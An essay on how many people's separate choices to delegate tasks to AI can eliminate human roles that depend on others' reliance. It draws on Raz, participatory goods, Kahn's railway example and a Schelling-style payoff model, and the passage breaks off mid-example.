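# How other people's delegation to AI affects the human roles that remain open

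## Delegation, roles and the case for letting each person choose

People now hand a wide range of tasks and decisions to AI systems. Whether or not this benefits them, it also affects other people, because much human work exists only while somebody asks for it. If enough of those who ask turn to AI, a person who wanted to keep doing the work can lose it.

Suppose a freelance translator translates contracts and letters from Portuguese into English for a dozen regular clients. She likes the work and wants to keep doing it herself, so she uses no AI. Over two years, most of her clients start using AI to translate their documents. Some stop sending her work, and a few ask her to check the AI's draft for a lower fee. Nobody has told her to stop, and she can still translate a novel for pleasure. But because of her clients' choices rather than her own, she is no longer the person a dozen firms depend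 on to tell them what a contract says.

*Delegation* here means handing a task or decision to an AI system. It is full when no human judgement is involved. A client who signs a document relying only on the machine's translation has delegated the translation fully, while one who pays for a human check has delegated part of it. A *role* is a recognised position, such as doctor, juror or translator, with tasks that others expect its holder to perform. This expectation distinguishes a role from an activity, so a person can translate alone but needs clients to be a translator. An *individual setting* is a person's choice about how much AI does for them, which doesn't bind anyone else. The translator has chosen to use no AI, and most of her clients have chosen to have it do almost everything.

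### Why individual settings look sufficient

The individual-setting view holds that good personal controls are enough, because if everyone can decide how much AI does for them, those who want to keep working and making decisions will do so. This view has a lot of merit.

People differ in which tasks they want to do themselves. One person would never let AI write a condolence letter but would gladly let it do their taxes, while another may enjoy doing taxes. Any single rule about which tasks should stay human would be wrong for many people. A personal setting avoids this problem by letting each person choose what to delegate.

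Nobody has to use the technology, either. In the essay *Harmful Options*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes the intuition behind this point before questioning it. If you are doing X and someone offers you Y, which you know to be worse, you can keep doing X. On this view, a rational person should never lose by having more options.

Protecting translation would also require somebody to rank it above whatever the clients would have done with the money, and to explain why translators deserve protection and switchboard operators did not. The first reader to reply to Yudkowsky's essay asked whom people should trust to remove their choices, and that question is no easier when the choices belong to the translator's clients. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expresses a related worry about concentration, favouring AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape"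 over AI whose benefits or control lie with a few. Letting each person choose also treats translators and clients alike. If the translator may refuse AI for reasons of her own, it is hard to see why her clients should need better reasons to accept it. Some people who use machine translation could never have paid her anyway.

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their own lives, and they felt this outweighed even serious errors. A German lawyer used chatbots for translation in her practice, though she said they can present wrong results so believably that she found it hard to tell the difference. But participants rarely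 felt they had power over what AI would do to society. A German actor and writer described "a feeling of powerlessness" about it. The researchers stress that these are perceptions, and the study recruited only people who use chatbots every day, so a translator who had lost work to a chatbot would have been included only if she also used one daily.

### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on individual settings. It reports a survey, conducted between April and July 2026, of 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey had 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, from travel and household management to mental health and personal finance. Each respondent evaluated one randomly drawn scenario from every area, for a total of 2,601 evaluations. The central question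 was how much of the task the respondent would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

Respondents wanted the AI to do none of the task in 16.0% of evaluations, a little in 17.7%, a moderate amount in 25.6%, a lot in 25.8% and all of it in 15.0%. On a scale from 0 to 4, they wanted to delegate the most in travel and communication, with averages of 2.40 and 2.37, and the least in mental health and emotional support, at 1.51. This is good evidence that people differ in how much they want to delegate, and that the same person wants to delegate more of some tasks than others.

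Wheeler and colleagues then looked at which attitudes were associated with wanting more automation, adjusting for the others. Trust in the AI had the strongest association. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with wanting about 0.47 of a point more automation. People also wanted to delegate more if they wanted the AI to take the lead, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. Worry that life would become less fulfilling was weakly associated with wanting to delegate less. The researchers also asked how much each task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about, and the answers had no detectable relation to how much the respondent would delegate. Even that question would miss most of what matters to the translator, because her clients see her as a supplier rather than as someone they care about.

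Respondents who were open to some AI involvement were asked to describe how they would like it to work. In 70.4% of the usable answers on translation, they wanted the AI to carry out the task itself, compared with 48.0% across all scenarios. The figure is rough because scenarios averaged fewer than 60 evaluations each, one researcher did the coding, and people who wanted no AI at all were not asked the question. Respondents were also judging imagined situations, and most were already comfortable with AI. The figure reflects clients' preferences, since the scenario concerned translating one's own documents or conversations. People who do a job for a living can answer differently. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier audit by Shao and colleagues, covering 844 tasks in 104 US professions, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. When the client and the worker have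 different preferences, the client decides where to send the document.

Greater trust in human workers does not guarantee that people will choose them over AI. On average, respondents trusted human workers more than AI agents working alone (3.41 against 3.02 out of 5), but in about two fifths of evaluations they still wanted the AI to do a lot or all of the task.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude from this that a single scale from "human" to "machine" is too crude. They separate four things a person might set: how much of the task the AI carries out, how far the person stays involved, who leads, and who has authority over consequential steps. Many respondents wanted the AI to do the work but wanted to make the final decisions themselves. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. They therefore propose agents with "configurable boundaries of autonomy", in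 which users choose where their approval is required and reserve the parts of a task they want to do themselves. This design is sensible and gives individuals much better control than an on-off switch. It would let the translator keep every stage of her work that she cares about, as long as people still send her work.

### Effects on other people in OpenAI's Model Spec

A company that trains AI models could in principle look beyond the user's own settings. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a version organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model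 Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a report in the German trade press, describes the new principle as helping users understand and decide for themselves.

The Spec does address other people, mostly under different headings. Newsroom America reports that care, another of the five values, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. The new version also expands the guidance on side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the rule on controlling side effects has moved from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can. The red lines, which Mowshowitz found unchanged, concern more serious harms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models to facilitate critical and high-severity harms such as acts of violence.

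The Spec covers more than the individual user, but a duty of care towards those affected works best when a single action harms an identifiable person. A translator is hardly affected when one client uses AI to translate a contract. She loses her position when most of her clients do the same over two years, and no model can detect that from one client's conversation.

It is also unclear what a model should do if it could see how delegation affects the roles left open to people. A passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose", because this replaces people's judgement with its own and so undermines their agency. An assistant that steered clients back to human translators to save the profession would come close to doing this. The objection to central judgement applies to a model as well as to a ministry. OpenAI (2026)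 addresses the effects on work elsewhere, in a public policy agenda published in June that lists workforce and economic transition among its priorities.

### Using AI, declining it, and living among people who use it

AI can touch the translator's role in three ways, and individual settings deal with them unequally well.

She might use AI herself. If she lets it draft and only corrects the result, she may get faster, lose some of her skill, or find that she no longer enjoys her working day. Yudkowsky explored the extreme case in *Free to Optimize* (2009). A powerful AI aims to ensure that you end up with at least $1,000,000, predicts that you will earn $999,750, and gives you the missing $250. But if the AI would have made up any shortfall, you would have had your million without working, and the outcome no longer depends on your effort. Help of this kind can make a person's work pointless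 even while they keep doing it. This is also the problem that a personal setting fits best, because the person affected controls the setting.

Or she might decline to use AI and still be affected by its availability. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky argues that extra options can hurt. He imagines a computer game with side corridors that bypass every enemy and lead straight to the goal, while still giving the player all the items and experience. He suggests that the game would be less fun even for a player who never took the corridors but could always see them. One reader of the essay, who plays Skyrim on a high difficulty setting, described being tempted to lower it after every hard battle. The translator who spends an hour on one clause, knowing that a machine would produce something passable in a second, may feel much the same.

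The essay relies on research suggesting that people are less happy when they have more to choose from, but that research is less reliable than the example. A later comment points to work, cited by the economist Tyler Cowen, that suggests no significant effect. The corridor argument depends only on people knowing that an easier path exists. A person can also adopt partial remedies alone. Yudkowsky orders dessert quickly and then puts the menu away, and the translator can remove the software from her computer.

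She cannot remove AI from her clients' computers, and their use of it affects her separately from her own. If she alone had access to AI and declined it, the work may be a little spoiled for her, but her clients would need her as much as before. If her clients had AI and she did not, she would lose her role even though she had nothing to misuse or decline. You can go on doing something only if it remains available. An activity usually does, but whether a role does depends on what other people do with AI. That dependence is the subject from here on. At the scale of whole economies and states, it is part of what writers on AI call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as institutions stop needing human participation.

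Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) is an early statement of this idea. It discusses the Culture, the rich and peaceful society of Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the Culture's ships and cities, and its human citizens live for centuries in perfect health with almost everything they want. Banks writes that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless, which its people satisfy through good works among less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds could do this work better and faster, so they don't need the humans' help, even though "the humans need to be needed".

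The essay compares this with Narnia, where four children help defeat the White Witch, although the lion Aslan musters the army and defeats her. Nobody takes the children's role from them, but it is unnecessary because Aslan could do all of it without them. Yudkowsky suggests either keeping superintelligences out of the places where human-level people live or giving those people a different emotional make-up. He rejects inventing small roles "to supply meaning" when any Mind could instantly fill them better.

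One reader objected that weaker parties keep a role through trade, since even a country that is better at making everything gains by buying some goods from a less productive neighbour. Another answered that this fails once humans and Minds draw on the same resources, because a Mind could produce more with whatever sustains the human. Whether a stronger mind makes everyone else superfluous therefore also depends on the resources it needs and what else it could be doing.

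Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligent Minds, while the translator's clients have only a program that does one of her tasks well enough. His point that a person's position can change without anyone acting on that person still applies to her, but the remedies apply less well. A translator who didn't need to be needed would mind the loss less, but her clients would still leave. A designer can decide to keep Minds from competing with people, and Yudkowsky resolves in the essay not to create a sentient superintelligence on his own authority. The translator has no such designer to appeal to, because a dozen clients are each deciding about their own documents.

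## Roles that exist only while other people rely on them

The translator lost her position even though she kept her skill. Whether a doctor, a juror or a parent could lose theirs in the same way depends on what each position needs in order to exist.

A *relied-on role* is a role that exists only while enough other people depend on a human to fill it. To apply this definition to a real case, we need to say who those people are, what they depend on the human for, and how many are enough. For example, a translator needs firms that depend on her to tell them in English what their Portuguese documents say. She might need at least six regular clients to make a living, whereas a parent needs only one child to have the role.

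The word "depend" has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, the firms depend on the translator only if they would have no usable translation without her. In the weak sense, they depend on her if they leave the job to her and act on the result, so that her mistakes become their problem, even if they had alternatives. The weak sense is more useful here because, in the strong sense, her clients stopped depending on her once good translation software came out, even if they all stayed, and nothing they did afterwards could change that. The humans in the Culture are in that position, since the Minds could always do their good works better. The translator, however, lost her role only when most of her clients left.

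It also matters what people depend on her for. The clients who now send her an AI draft still rely on her, but only to check it, and nobody now asks her for the part of the work she liked best. One could call this the same role with fewer tasks or a new, smaller role.

A role can also survive but no longer be open to a particular person. If a country goes from ten thousand translators to two hundred, the role still exists, but 9,800 people have to do something else. For most purposes, it matters more whether someone who wants the role can get it than whether anybody still holds it.

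Many roles contain an activity that a person can continue alone after the role has gone. A translator without clients, for example, can still translate poems at home. Other work, such as setting strangers' broken legs, can't be continued as a hobby.

Some roles don't require anyone to rely on them. People expect a town crier at a summer fair to shout the news, but nobody depends on him for it, so he will still have the job wherever they get their news.

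### Raz on social practices

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the lives open to a person depend on what other people do. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he observes that a person can practise medicine only in a society that recognises such a practice. The same is true even of bird watching, because looking at birds makes someone a bird watcher only where people recognise something of the kind as a pastime. Raz calls these background patterns "social forms", which the University of London's *How to Live a Life* (2015) explains as modes of behaviour that people widely practise.

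Raz (2001) stated the idea more exactly in *The Practice of Value*. His "special social dependence thesis" is that "some values exist only if there are (or were) social practices sustaining them". A group has a sustaining practice if its members behave roughly as they would if they knew of the value, and do so because they openly believe that behaving this way is worthwhile. They needn't understand the value well. Raz's favourite example is opera. Excellence in conducting operas didn't exist before people started composing, staging and attending them. Raz counts the goods of social institutions and roles among these values. He adds a second, general thesis that nearly all other values depend on these, at least for their point. Freedom, for instance, can exist without anyone noticing it, but it matters because it lets people pursue other things of value.

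Translation keeps its value when the clients leave, because the words "or were" in Raz's thesis mean that once a practice has created a value, the value remains even if the practice dies out. Greek tragedy is still excellent, and people can learn this from the texts alone. The excellence of a well-translated contract lasts in the same way. But a role is a position that somebody holds now, so it can end with the practice. The Athenian festivals that staged new tragedies ended long ago, and nobody today can be one of their playwrights, however well they write. The claim that roles disappear when people stop relying on them therefore requires, in addition to Raz's thesis, the premise that a role consists partly of what other people currently expect.

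Raz also denies that a practice makes something good merely by existing. The practices that made friendship possible also made forms of betrayal possible. Courts once relied on public executioners, and few people would want that role back. We can know that a role would end if people stopped relying on it without knowing whether its loss would be bad.

The person who holds the role often does mind losing it, and *Autonomy and Options*, a philosophical paper on how much choice people need, helps explain why. It describes a man who has organised his life around family farming when market pressure drives family farms out of business. He may still have many other occupations to choose from, but the paper argues that he also needs "vital options", the ones a person must keep in order to go on living the life they have chosen. It quotes Raz's observation that the longer and more deeply people commit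 themselves to a project, the less able they are to drop it and take up a substitute. For a fifty-year-old translator, a job opening in logistics is an option, but probably not a vital one. The paper grants that a person's interest in a vital option doesn't by itself give them a claim to it.

In *Taking Raz Seriously*, Penner quotes Raz's view that the autonomous life "depends on the general character of one's environment and culture". If Raz is right, the setting each person chooses for their own AI is only a small part of what determines how freely they live.

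### Goods that people can only enjoy together

The legal philosopher Denise Réaume used the term *participatory goods* for one kind of good that nobody can have alone. *Group Rights*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts these goods with clean air, which everyone in a town may share but each person breathes separately, and which would be just as good for me if it did nothing for you. My enjoyment of a team game or a convivial party depends on other people enjoying it too. *Rights and Participatory Goods* (Morauta 2005) gives the standard definition, which is that a good is participatory if it consists in an activity that requires more than one person. When two friends spend an evening talking, for example, the talking is at least part of what is good about the friendship, not just a means of producing it.

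Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, distinguishes three kinds of goods. *Collective goods*, such as national security, take collective action to produce. *Public goods*, such as street lighting, can be enjoyed by many people without leaving less for each other. *Common goods*, such as a culture or a party's conviviality, can be enjoyed only communally. Marmor takes the last idea from Jeremy Waldron but disagrees about who benefits. Waldron held that common goods have worth to the members of a group considered together, not to each member separately. Marmor replies that the party is what is convivial, but its conviviality is good for the individual guests. This seems right, and it also applies to roles. A translator has her role only while other people rely on her, but she herself loses something when they stop.

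A relied-on role is a participatory good only for the person who holds it. A translator can't be relied on alone, just as she can't hold a conversation alone. When two friends stop seeing each other, both lose the friendship, but a client who leaves a translator still gets a translation. The client wanted the document and never valued the joint activity for its own sake. Marmor allows for common goods with some division of labour between producers and consumers, such as literature. Professional roles divide the labour much further, and the consumers can often get what they want elsewhere. So people who would never give up their friends may give up their translator without noticing that they have ended a joint activity.

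The difference also affects how willing people have to be. Morauta discusses the view that friendship has its particular value only if both friends take part voluntarily. Reliance requires less willingness. A client who uses the translator because a bank insists on a human translation may resent the expense and still depend on her to get the contract right.

*Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy* (Goemans, 2018) distinguishes *threshold actions*, without which a participatory good would not exist, from *surplus actions*, which the good could do without. Five-a-side football needs ten players, so an eleventh is surplus. If the translator needs six clients to make a living and has nine, three are surplus, and any three can leave before the loss of another would end her role.

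### Positional, network and public goods

A relied-on role is easily mistaken for one of several other goods economists have studied whose value to one person depends on other people.

The economist Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) introduced *positional goods*, such as a senior post or a house in an unspoilt spot, whose worth to a person depends on how that person ranks against others. Effort can't make them more plentiful. A role that exists because others rely on it needn't be scarce in this way. If a district has enough patients for two doctors, the second takes nothing that the first needs, but both lose work if the patients go elsewhere. In practice, relied-on roles and positional goods overlap. Some people want to be the best translator in town more than they want to translate. And as clients leave, the remaining work goes to those with the highest standing, so a role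 that was open to anyone competent becomes a positional good.

*Network goods*, such as telephones, gain value as more people use them. The only telephone in the world would be useless. As with roles, people can be worse off because others have left. But telephone owners benefit from other people having telephones, while a translator gains little from more translators and needs people who want translations. An online marketplace is a closer comparison because its sellers want buyers rather than more sellers. Even so, a seller who only wants the money would be just as well off inheriting it, while someone who wants to be relied on still needs people to rely on them.

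Economists call something a *public good* if nobody can exclude others from it and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for the next. The translator's position meets neither condition, because any client can take its work away from her and a contract that goes to her doesn't go to a colleague. The general habit of using human translators is closer to a public good. Marmor points out that a society that does not tolerate torture has a public atmosphere that everyone in it can enjoy. Similarly, on a smaller scale, anyone hoping to become a translator benefits from the habit of using translators, whoever pays for it, and no single client has much reason to keep it going.

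None of these categories is fixed. Radio broadcasts were once a public good because broadcasters could not easily stop anyone from tuning in, but *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that this is no longer true in the digital age. Technology can also create or eliminate a role that people rely on. Clients first turned to the translator because they could not read Portuguese and had no machine that could.

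### Testing the definition

If everyone else hands their garden over to machines, a woman who grows roses alone behind a high wall may find it harder to buy good compost, but she can go on as before. Nobody depended on her, so the definition correctly leaves her out. Raz's account helps to explain why the case is so clear. Much of gardening is pure sensory pleasure and the beauty of nature, which are among the few things Raz says need no sustaining practice. The rest, such as the idea of a well-planned border, came from other gardeners but can outlive them. Independence from others has limits, though. *Autonomy and Options* accepts that a plan to live alone in nature for a long time, like Thoreau's, could be worthwhile. But it adds that most people form their plans from what their society offers, and that radically unconventional plans may end up making no sense.

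A village doctor is at the opposite extreme from the translator. If everyone else in the village takes their symptoms to an AI, she has no patients, even though she still has her clinic and her medical degree. She can't practice medicine on her own, as the translator can keep working on her poems, so she loses the activity along with the role. The definition is right about this case if it is applied one task at a time, because the villagers might trust the AI to diagnose them and still want the doctor to set a fracture or sit with a dying relative. How much of her role survives then depends on whether those visits are enough to keep the clinic open.

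Jurors are a harder case because they have no customers. Courts rely on juries because the law requires it, and defendants can't individually go elsewhere. If a legislature replaced juries with AI, the role would end, as the definition implies. But if eleven of the twelve jurors privately asked an AI for a verdict and voted as it suggested, the twelfth would still have her seat and her vote. The court would believe it was relying on twelve people when it had one human judgement and eleven copies of an AI's. She would also have lost the chance to persuade anyone, which is much of a juror's job. According to *The Common Good*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in public roles like this must reason from common interests rather than as private individuals, and a juror who just repeats an AI's verdict hasn't reasoned at all. So the definition works only if depending on a human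 means depending on that human's judgement, rather than just having their name on the verdict form. Read that way, it correctly implies that the role has nearly disappeared in this case, even though all twelve seats are filled.

For a parent, "everyone else" could mean other parents or the parent's own child. If all the other parents on the street leave bedtime to a machine, a father who reads to his daughter may feel odd, but she relies on him as much as before. He loses part of his role only if she turns elsewhere, taking her homework and then her worries to an AI. Even then he is still her father, as he will be when she is forty and needs nothing from him. The definition therefore fits the work of bringing up a child, but not parenthood as a whole. *The Common Good* makes the related point that parents have to care about their children and give weight to their interests, as well as feed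 and clothe them. A machine could take over the feeding and clothing, but parents would still have the duty to care.

Morauta uses speaking one's native language as an example of a participatory good, and notes that nobody can enjoy it unless others speak the language too. The last fluent speaker of a language has lost this good. Other speakers talked with her rather than relying on her for a service, so the definition of a relied-on role rightly excludes being a fluent speaker, although her loss may be worse than the translator's loss of customers. Delegation can still help cause it, if young people who can get anything translated see no reason to learn their grandparents' language. Linguists and grandchildren may also rely on her more than ever because they have nobody else to ask. Her role as a teacher is then a relied-on one, at least until there are enough recordings for a machine to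 teach from, but she still has no other fluent speaker to talk with.

Finally, suppose that a clinic leaves every diagnosis to AI, and its owner pays an actor to wear a white coat and deliver the results as if they were his own. The actor loses nothing when other people delegate to AI, since that is why he has a job. The patients think they rely on his judgement, but he doesn't exercise any. The owner does rely on him to perform convincingly. He therefore has a relied-on role as an actor but not as a doctor, which seems right.

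The case is more troubling if the person in the role is the one deceived. Out of kindness, the translator's old clients might keep sending her contracts and praising her work, but delete it and use the machine's version. By the definition, her role no longer exists, though she would say that nothing had changed. She would surely feel cheated if she found out, and it would be odd to tell her that the discovery was the only thing that had gone wrong. This counts against the view that a life can go badly only in ways the person experiences, which implies that she loses nothing while she is deceived. Her clients also lack a sustaining practice in Raz's sense, because they don't believe that the work they ask for is worth having. Yudkowsky's objection to inventing small roles to supply meaning applies to what they are doing.

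### What people get from being relied on

When people lose a role, they can replace its pay with money from another source. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, identify four goods that people seek in work and can't buy. *Excellence* is developing a skill and achieving things with it. *Social contribution* is doing something of value for society. *Community* is doing things together with others on fairly free and equal terms, and *recognition* is other people's regard. To argue that these goods are separate, they describe jobs that provide some without the others. A lonely gravedigger can see that her work matters to society but have no company, praise or sense of mastery. The young Marx, struggling with difficult ideas, had excellence but very little of the other goods. People who make cheap decorations together may have good company but produce nothing important.

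Since the goods come apart, some of them may survive the loss of a role better than others.

Excellence has the best prospects. Gheaus and Herzog describe it as a relation between the worker and the work, so it doesn't require anyone else to want the result. The translator can keep getting better at translating Portuguese poetry for the rest of her life, but she may lack the time. They note that mastering something takes sustained effort, and that people with jobs and dependants seldom have enough time for it in the evenings. A translator who has to take a warehouse job may therefore lose her skill as well, though a basic income would let her keep practising. Gheaus and Herzog accept that such an income would make it much less important for people to find these goods in paid work. A basic income wouldn't help the village doctor, who needs patients to practise.

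Gheaus and Herzog cite research in which people were more satisfied and motivated in jobs that let them use varied skills, finish whole tasks and get feedback on how they did. The kind of feedback a client gives by complaining about a clause in a contract is also hard to arrange for a hobby, though a good teacher or a demanding friend might come close.

A person needs other people for company, but they don't have to rely on her. Gheaus and Herzog mention shared hobbies and civic groups as alternatives to the workplace, and a circle of amateur translators could meet every week without a single client, as long as its members turned up. Community is a participatory good in this sense, and it is threatened when other people lose interest in taking part.

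Only some recognition depends on being useful to others. People can win admiration for things that nobody needs, as chess players do. Gheaus and Herzog's example is a comedian who gets laughs with sexist jokes that he doesn't find very funny. But a hobby can't supply recognition for having been of use. The political philosopher Michael Sandel means this kind of recognition when he speaks of "contributive justice", which Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* describes as the positive recognition of a person's contribution and role in society. Sandel believes that much of the resentment behind populist politics comes from working people's sense that prestige goes to those who manage money rather than those who produce valuable goods. If he is right, people can feel the absence of this recognition while they still have jobs, and they will probably feel it at least as much once nobody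 wants their work.

Contribution is the good that depends most on other people's actual reliance. It can be unpaid, and Gheaus and Herzog note that volunteers do a good deal of society's care work, but it has to make somebody better off. A retired translator who helps a newly arrived family with their letters from the council is contributing if they use her help, but not if they have already translated the letters with a phone and are just being polite. The case is less clear if they could have used the phone but came to her instead, because they relied on her but would have managed without her. Some people will find that satisfying enough. Others want to make a difference that nothing else would have made, and loyal clients can't give them that once the machine is good enough.

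How much a person loses with a relied-on role therefore depends largely on how much contribution matters compared with the other goods of work. Gheaus and Herzog treat it as one good among four. *Good Work*, a later paper, argues that this underrates it, because most people want work, and want to realise themselves through it, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. Doing something good for others may even be enough to make otherwise tolerable work worthwhile for someone who values contributing. If Gheaus and Herzog have the balance right, a translator with enough money, free time and friends could recover most of what she had lost by translating as a pastime, but if *Good Work* is right, she could still feel that the pastime lacked a point. The research that Gheaus and Herzog cite can't settle the matter. It links a sense of meaning at work to job satisfaction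 and to staying with an employer, but it covers people who have jobs, so it offers little evidence of how they would fare with the skill and the companionship but nobody to do the work for.

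## How separate choices can remove an option nobody voted to remove

The translator's clients each decided how to get their next contract into English. Together, those decisions eliminated her position, though none of the clients had decided that she should lose it. Economists described this pattern long before AI, and their models help distinguish cases in which everyone ends up worse off from cases in which most people have good reason to give up the old arrangement.

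### The Ithaca railway

In his 1966 article *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger railway. According to Futility Closet's retelling, *A Closed Road*, the train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca year-round in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway didn't earn enough to continue, and its closure dismayed the people who had been avoiding it.

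The service ended in stages, though Futility Closet dates the closure to May 1959. According to *A train worth remembering* (2021), the Lehigh Valley, which ran the trains, said it was losing $4 million a year on passengers when it dropped its Black Diamond train in 1959. Its last intercity trains ran on 3 February 1961.

A traveller choosing between the train and driving on a fine day leaves out the value of having a train to fall back on in a snowstorm, because one person's drive has almost no effect on whether the train will still be running next January. The railway can charge people for journeys but not for the reassurance of having a train available. Suppose 5,000 residents would each pay $30 a year to keep the line open but spend only $10 a year on tickets, and the line costs $100,000 a year to run. The railway takes in $50,000 and closes, although the residents would together have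 paid $150,000 to keep it open.

Only the railway made a single large choice about the line itself. Kahn argued that the travellers' many small choices may not add up to what they would have chosen if someone had asked them about the line. He wrote that a consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his ...".

Kahn said only that the travellers would not necessarily have voted for closure, which is weaker than saying they would have voted to keep the line. Their dismay is some evidence that they would have done so, but people often regret losing things they wouldn't have paid for. If each resident in the example would have paid only $15, the line would have been worth $75,000 to them and closing it would have been sensible. Ticket sales would have been the same in both cases, so the railway couldn't have used its accounts to tell which case it was in.

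The translator's clients could make the same mistake. A firm might use a machine for routine letters and plan to send her the one contract a year where an error would be expensive. If all twelve of her clients do this, each is counting on the others to keep her in business, and she may have taken another job by the time one of those contracts arrives.

### Schelling's model of either-or choices

Kahn's travellers affected one another only through the railway's income. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling developed a more general model of choices between two options, where each person's result depends on how many others choose each one.

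The helmets in the title come from a 1969 *Newsweek* report, published after Teddy Green, a professional ice hockey player, suffered a serious head injury from a stick. One player said that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. Another, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing one whatever anybody thought, but Schelling adds that television viewers in Boston knew he still didn't.

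In the basic model, everyone is alike and chooses either Left or Right. Here, Left can stand for delegating to AI and Right for relying on a human practitioner. A person's payoff depends on their own choice and on how many others choose Right, but not on who those others are. Two curves can therefore describe the whole situation. One shows the payoff from choosing Left and the other the payoff from choosing Right, both plotted against the number of other people who choose Right. Wherever the Left curve is higher, a person does better by delegating.

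A *prisoner's dilemma* is a situation in which each person does better by one choice whatever others do, yet all would be better off if all chose otherwise. The original version has two people. Schelling gives four conditions for a version with many:

1. Everyone faces the same two options with the same payoffs.
2. One option is best for each person, whatever the others do.
3. Whichever option a person takes, they are better off the more other people take the individually worse one.
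4. There is some number k, greater than one, such that if at least k people take the individually worse option, they do better than if everybody had taken the individually better one. With fewer than k, they don't.

The number k is the *minimum viable coalition*, the smallest group whose members gain by holding back together even if nobody else does. If k is the whole population, an agreement is worthwhile only if everyone signs it. If k is smaller, a group of that size can gain without the others, though those who stay out gain even more, and the members may well resent this.

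The two curves can also cross, with the Right curve starting below the Left curve but rising more steeply and ending above it. This is an *assurance game*, in which holding back is each person's best choice only if enough others hold back too. Schelling points out that people can get stuck in the worse outcome, each waiting for the others to move. To get out, they need only be confident that enough others will switch, because nobody has a reason to go back once everyone has switched. A prisoner's dilemma calls for a different remedy, because people are still tempted to defect even after everyone has cooperated.

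### A worked example

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, everyone needs a professional service such as translation, and x is the share who rely on human practitioners. The numbers in this example are made up for illustration.

Relying on a human has a payoff of −2 + 10x, where x is the share of people who do so. The only person relying on a human gets about −2, because a practitioner with one client is expensive and out of practice. The payoff rises by 1 for every 10 percentage points added to that share, as practitioners become easier to find and better at their work.

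Delegating has a value of a + 4x, where a is the AI's value if there are no human practitioners. The 4x is what delegators gain when other people use human practitioners, who catch errors in documents everyone uses and maintain the know-how that AI systems and their users draw on.

| Value of a | Everyone relies on humans | One person delegates, the rest rely | Everyone delegates | One person relies, the rest delegate | Smallest group that breaks even by holding back |
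|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 | −2 | 50% |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 5 | −2 | 70% |
| 9 | 8 | 13 | 9 | −2 | none |

With a = 3, the town is in an assurance game. If everyone relies on humans, they each get 8, and anyone who switches to delegating gets 7. If everyone delegates, they each get 3, and anyone who goes back to a human gets −2. The tipping point is where −2 + 10x equals 3 + 4x, which gives x = 5/6. If 84 people rely on humans, the other 16 do better by joining them, but if only 83 do, those 83 start to switch to delegating. A smaller group can still gain if its members all rely on humans. If 60 people do, they get 4 each instead of the 3 they would get if everyone delegated. But the 40 delegators then get 5.4 each, so each member of the group is tempted to leave it.

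With a = 5, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Delegating always gives a person more points, 7 more when nobody relies on a human and 1 more when everybody does. So everyone delegates and gets 5, although they would each get 8 if they all relied on humans. Setting −2 + 10x equal to 5 gives a k of 70%. When exactly 70 people rely on humans, they each get 5, the same as under universal delegation, while the other 30 each get 7.8. Kahn's complaint applies fully here, because all 100 people would choose all-human over all-AI if the town voted. But unless the vote bound them, each would then do better by delegating.

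With a = 9, delegating still always gives a higher payoff, but universal delegation gives everyone 9 instead of 8. No coalition could gain by holding back, since k would have to be 110% of the town. These people have lost the human option and are better off, as people were when they stopped relying on switchboard operators. However, the payoffs cover only what people get from using the service, so they leave out the loss to a translator who wants to be relied on.

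The three cases can also happen in sequence as AI gets better or cheaper. Suppose the town starts with everyone relying on humans and a = 3. Nobody switches until a passes 4, when a person who delegates alone starts to get more than 8. Then everyone delegates, and their payoff falls from 8 to just over 4. They don't get back to 8 until a reaches 8. In this town, a small improvement in AI makes everyone much worse off, and it takes a large further improvement to make up for it.

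Returning a to its earlier value also doesn't reverse the process. If a rises to 5 and then falls back to 3, perhaps because the AI company raises its prices, everyone will continue to delegate. They would all prefer the situation they were in when a was last 3, but the first person to return to a human would get −2. Without an agreement, people start going back only if a falls below −2.

### A minority that cares more

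So far everyone in this town has had the same preferences, but real people's preferences differ. Suppose that relying on a human is worth 6 more to 20 of the 100 people than to the other 80, perhaps because they like dealing with a person or want translation to remain a trade that they or their children could take up. Relying on a human is then worth 4 + 10x to these 20. Let a be 9, so that the other 80 always do better by delegating.

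If everyone relies on humans, the 20 get 14 each and the 80 get 8 each. If everyone delegates, they all get 9. If only the 20 rely on humans, x is 0.2 and they get 6 each. The 20 therefore delegate too, and each ends up with 5 points less than if everyone had relied on humans.

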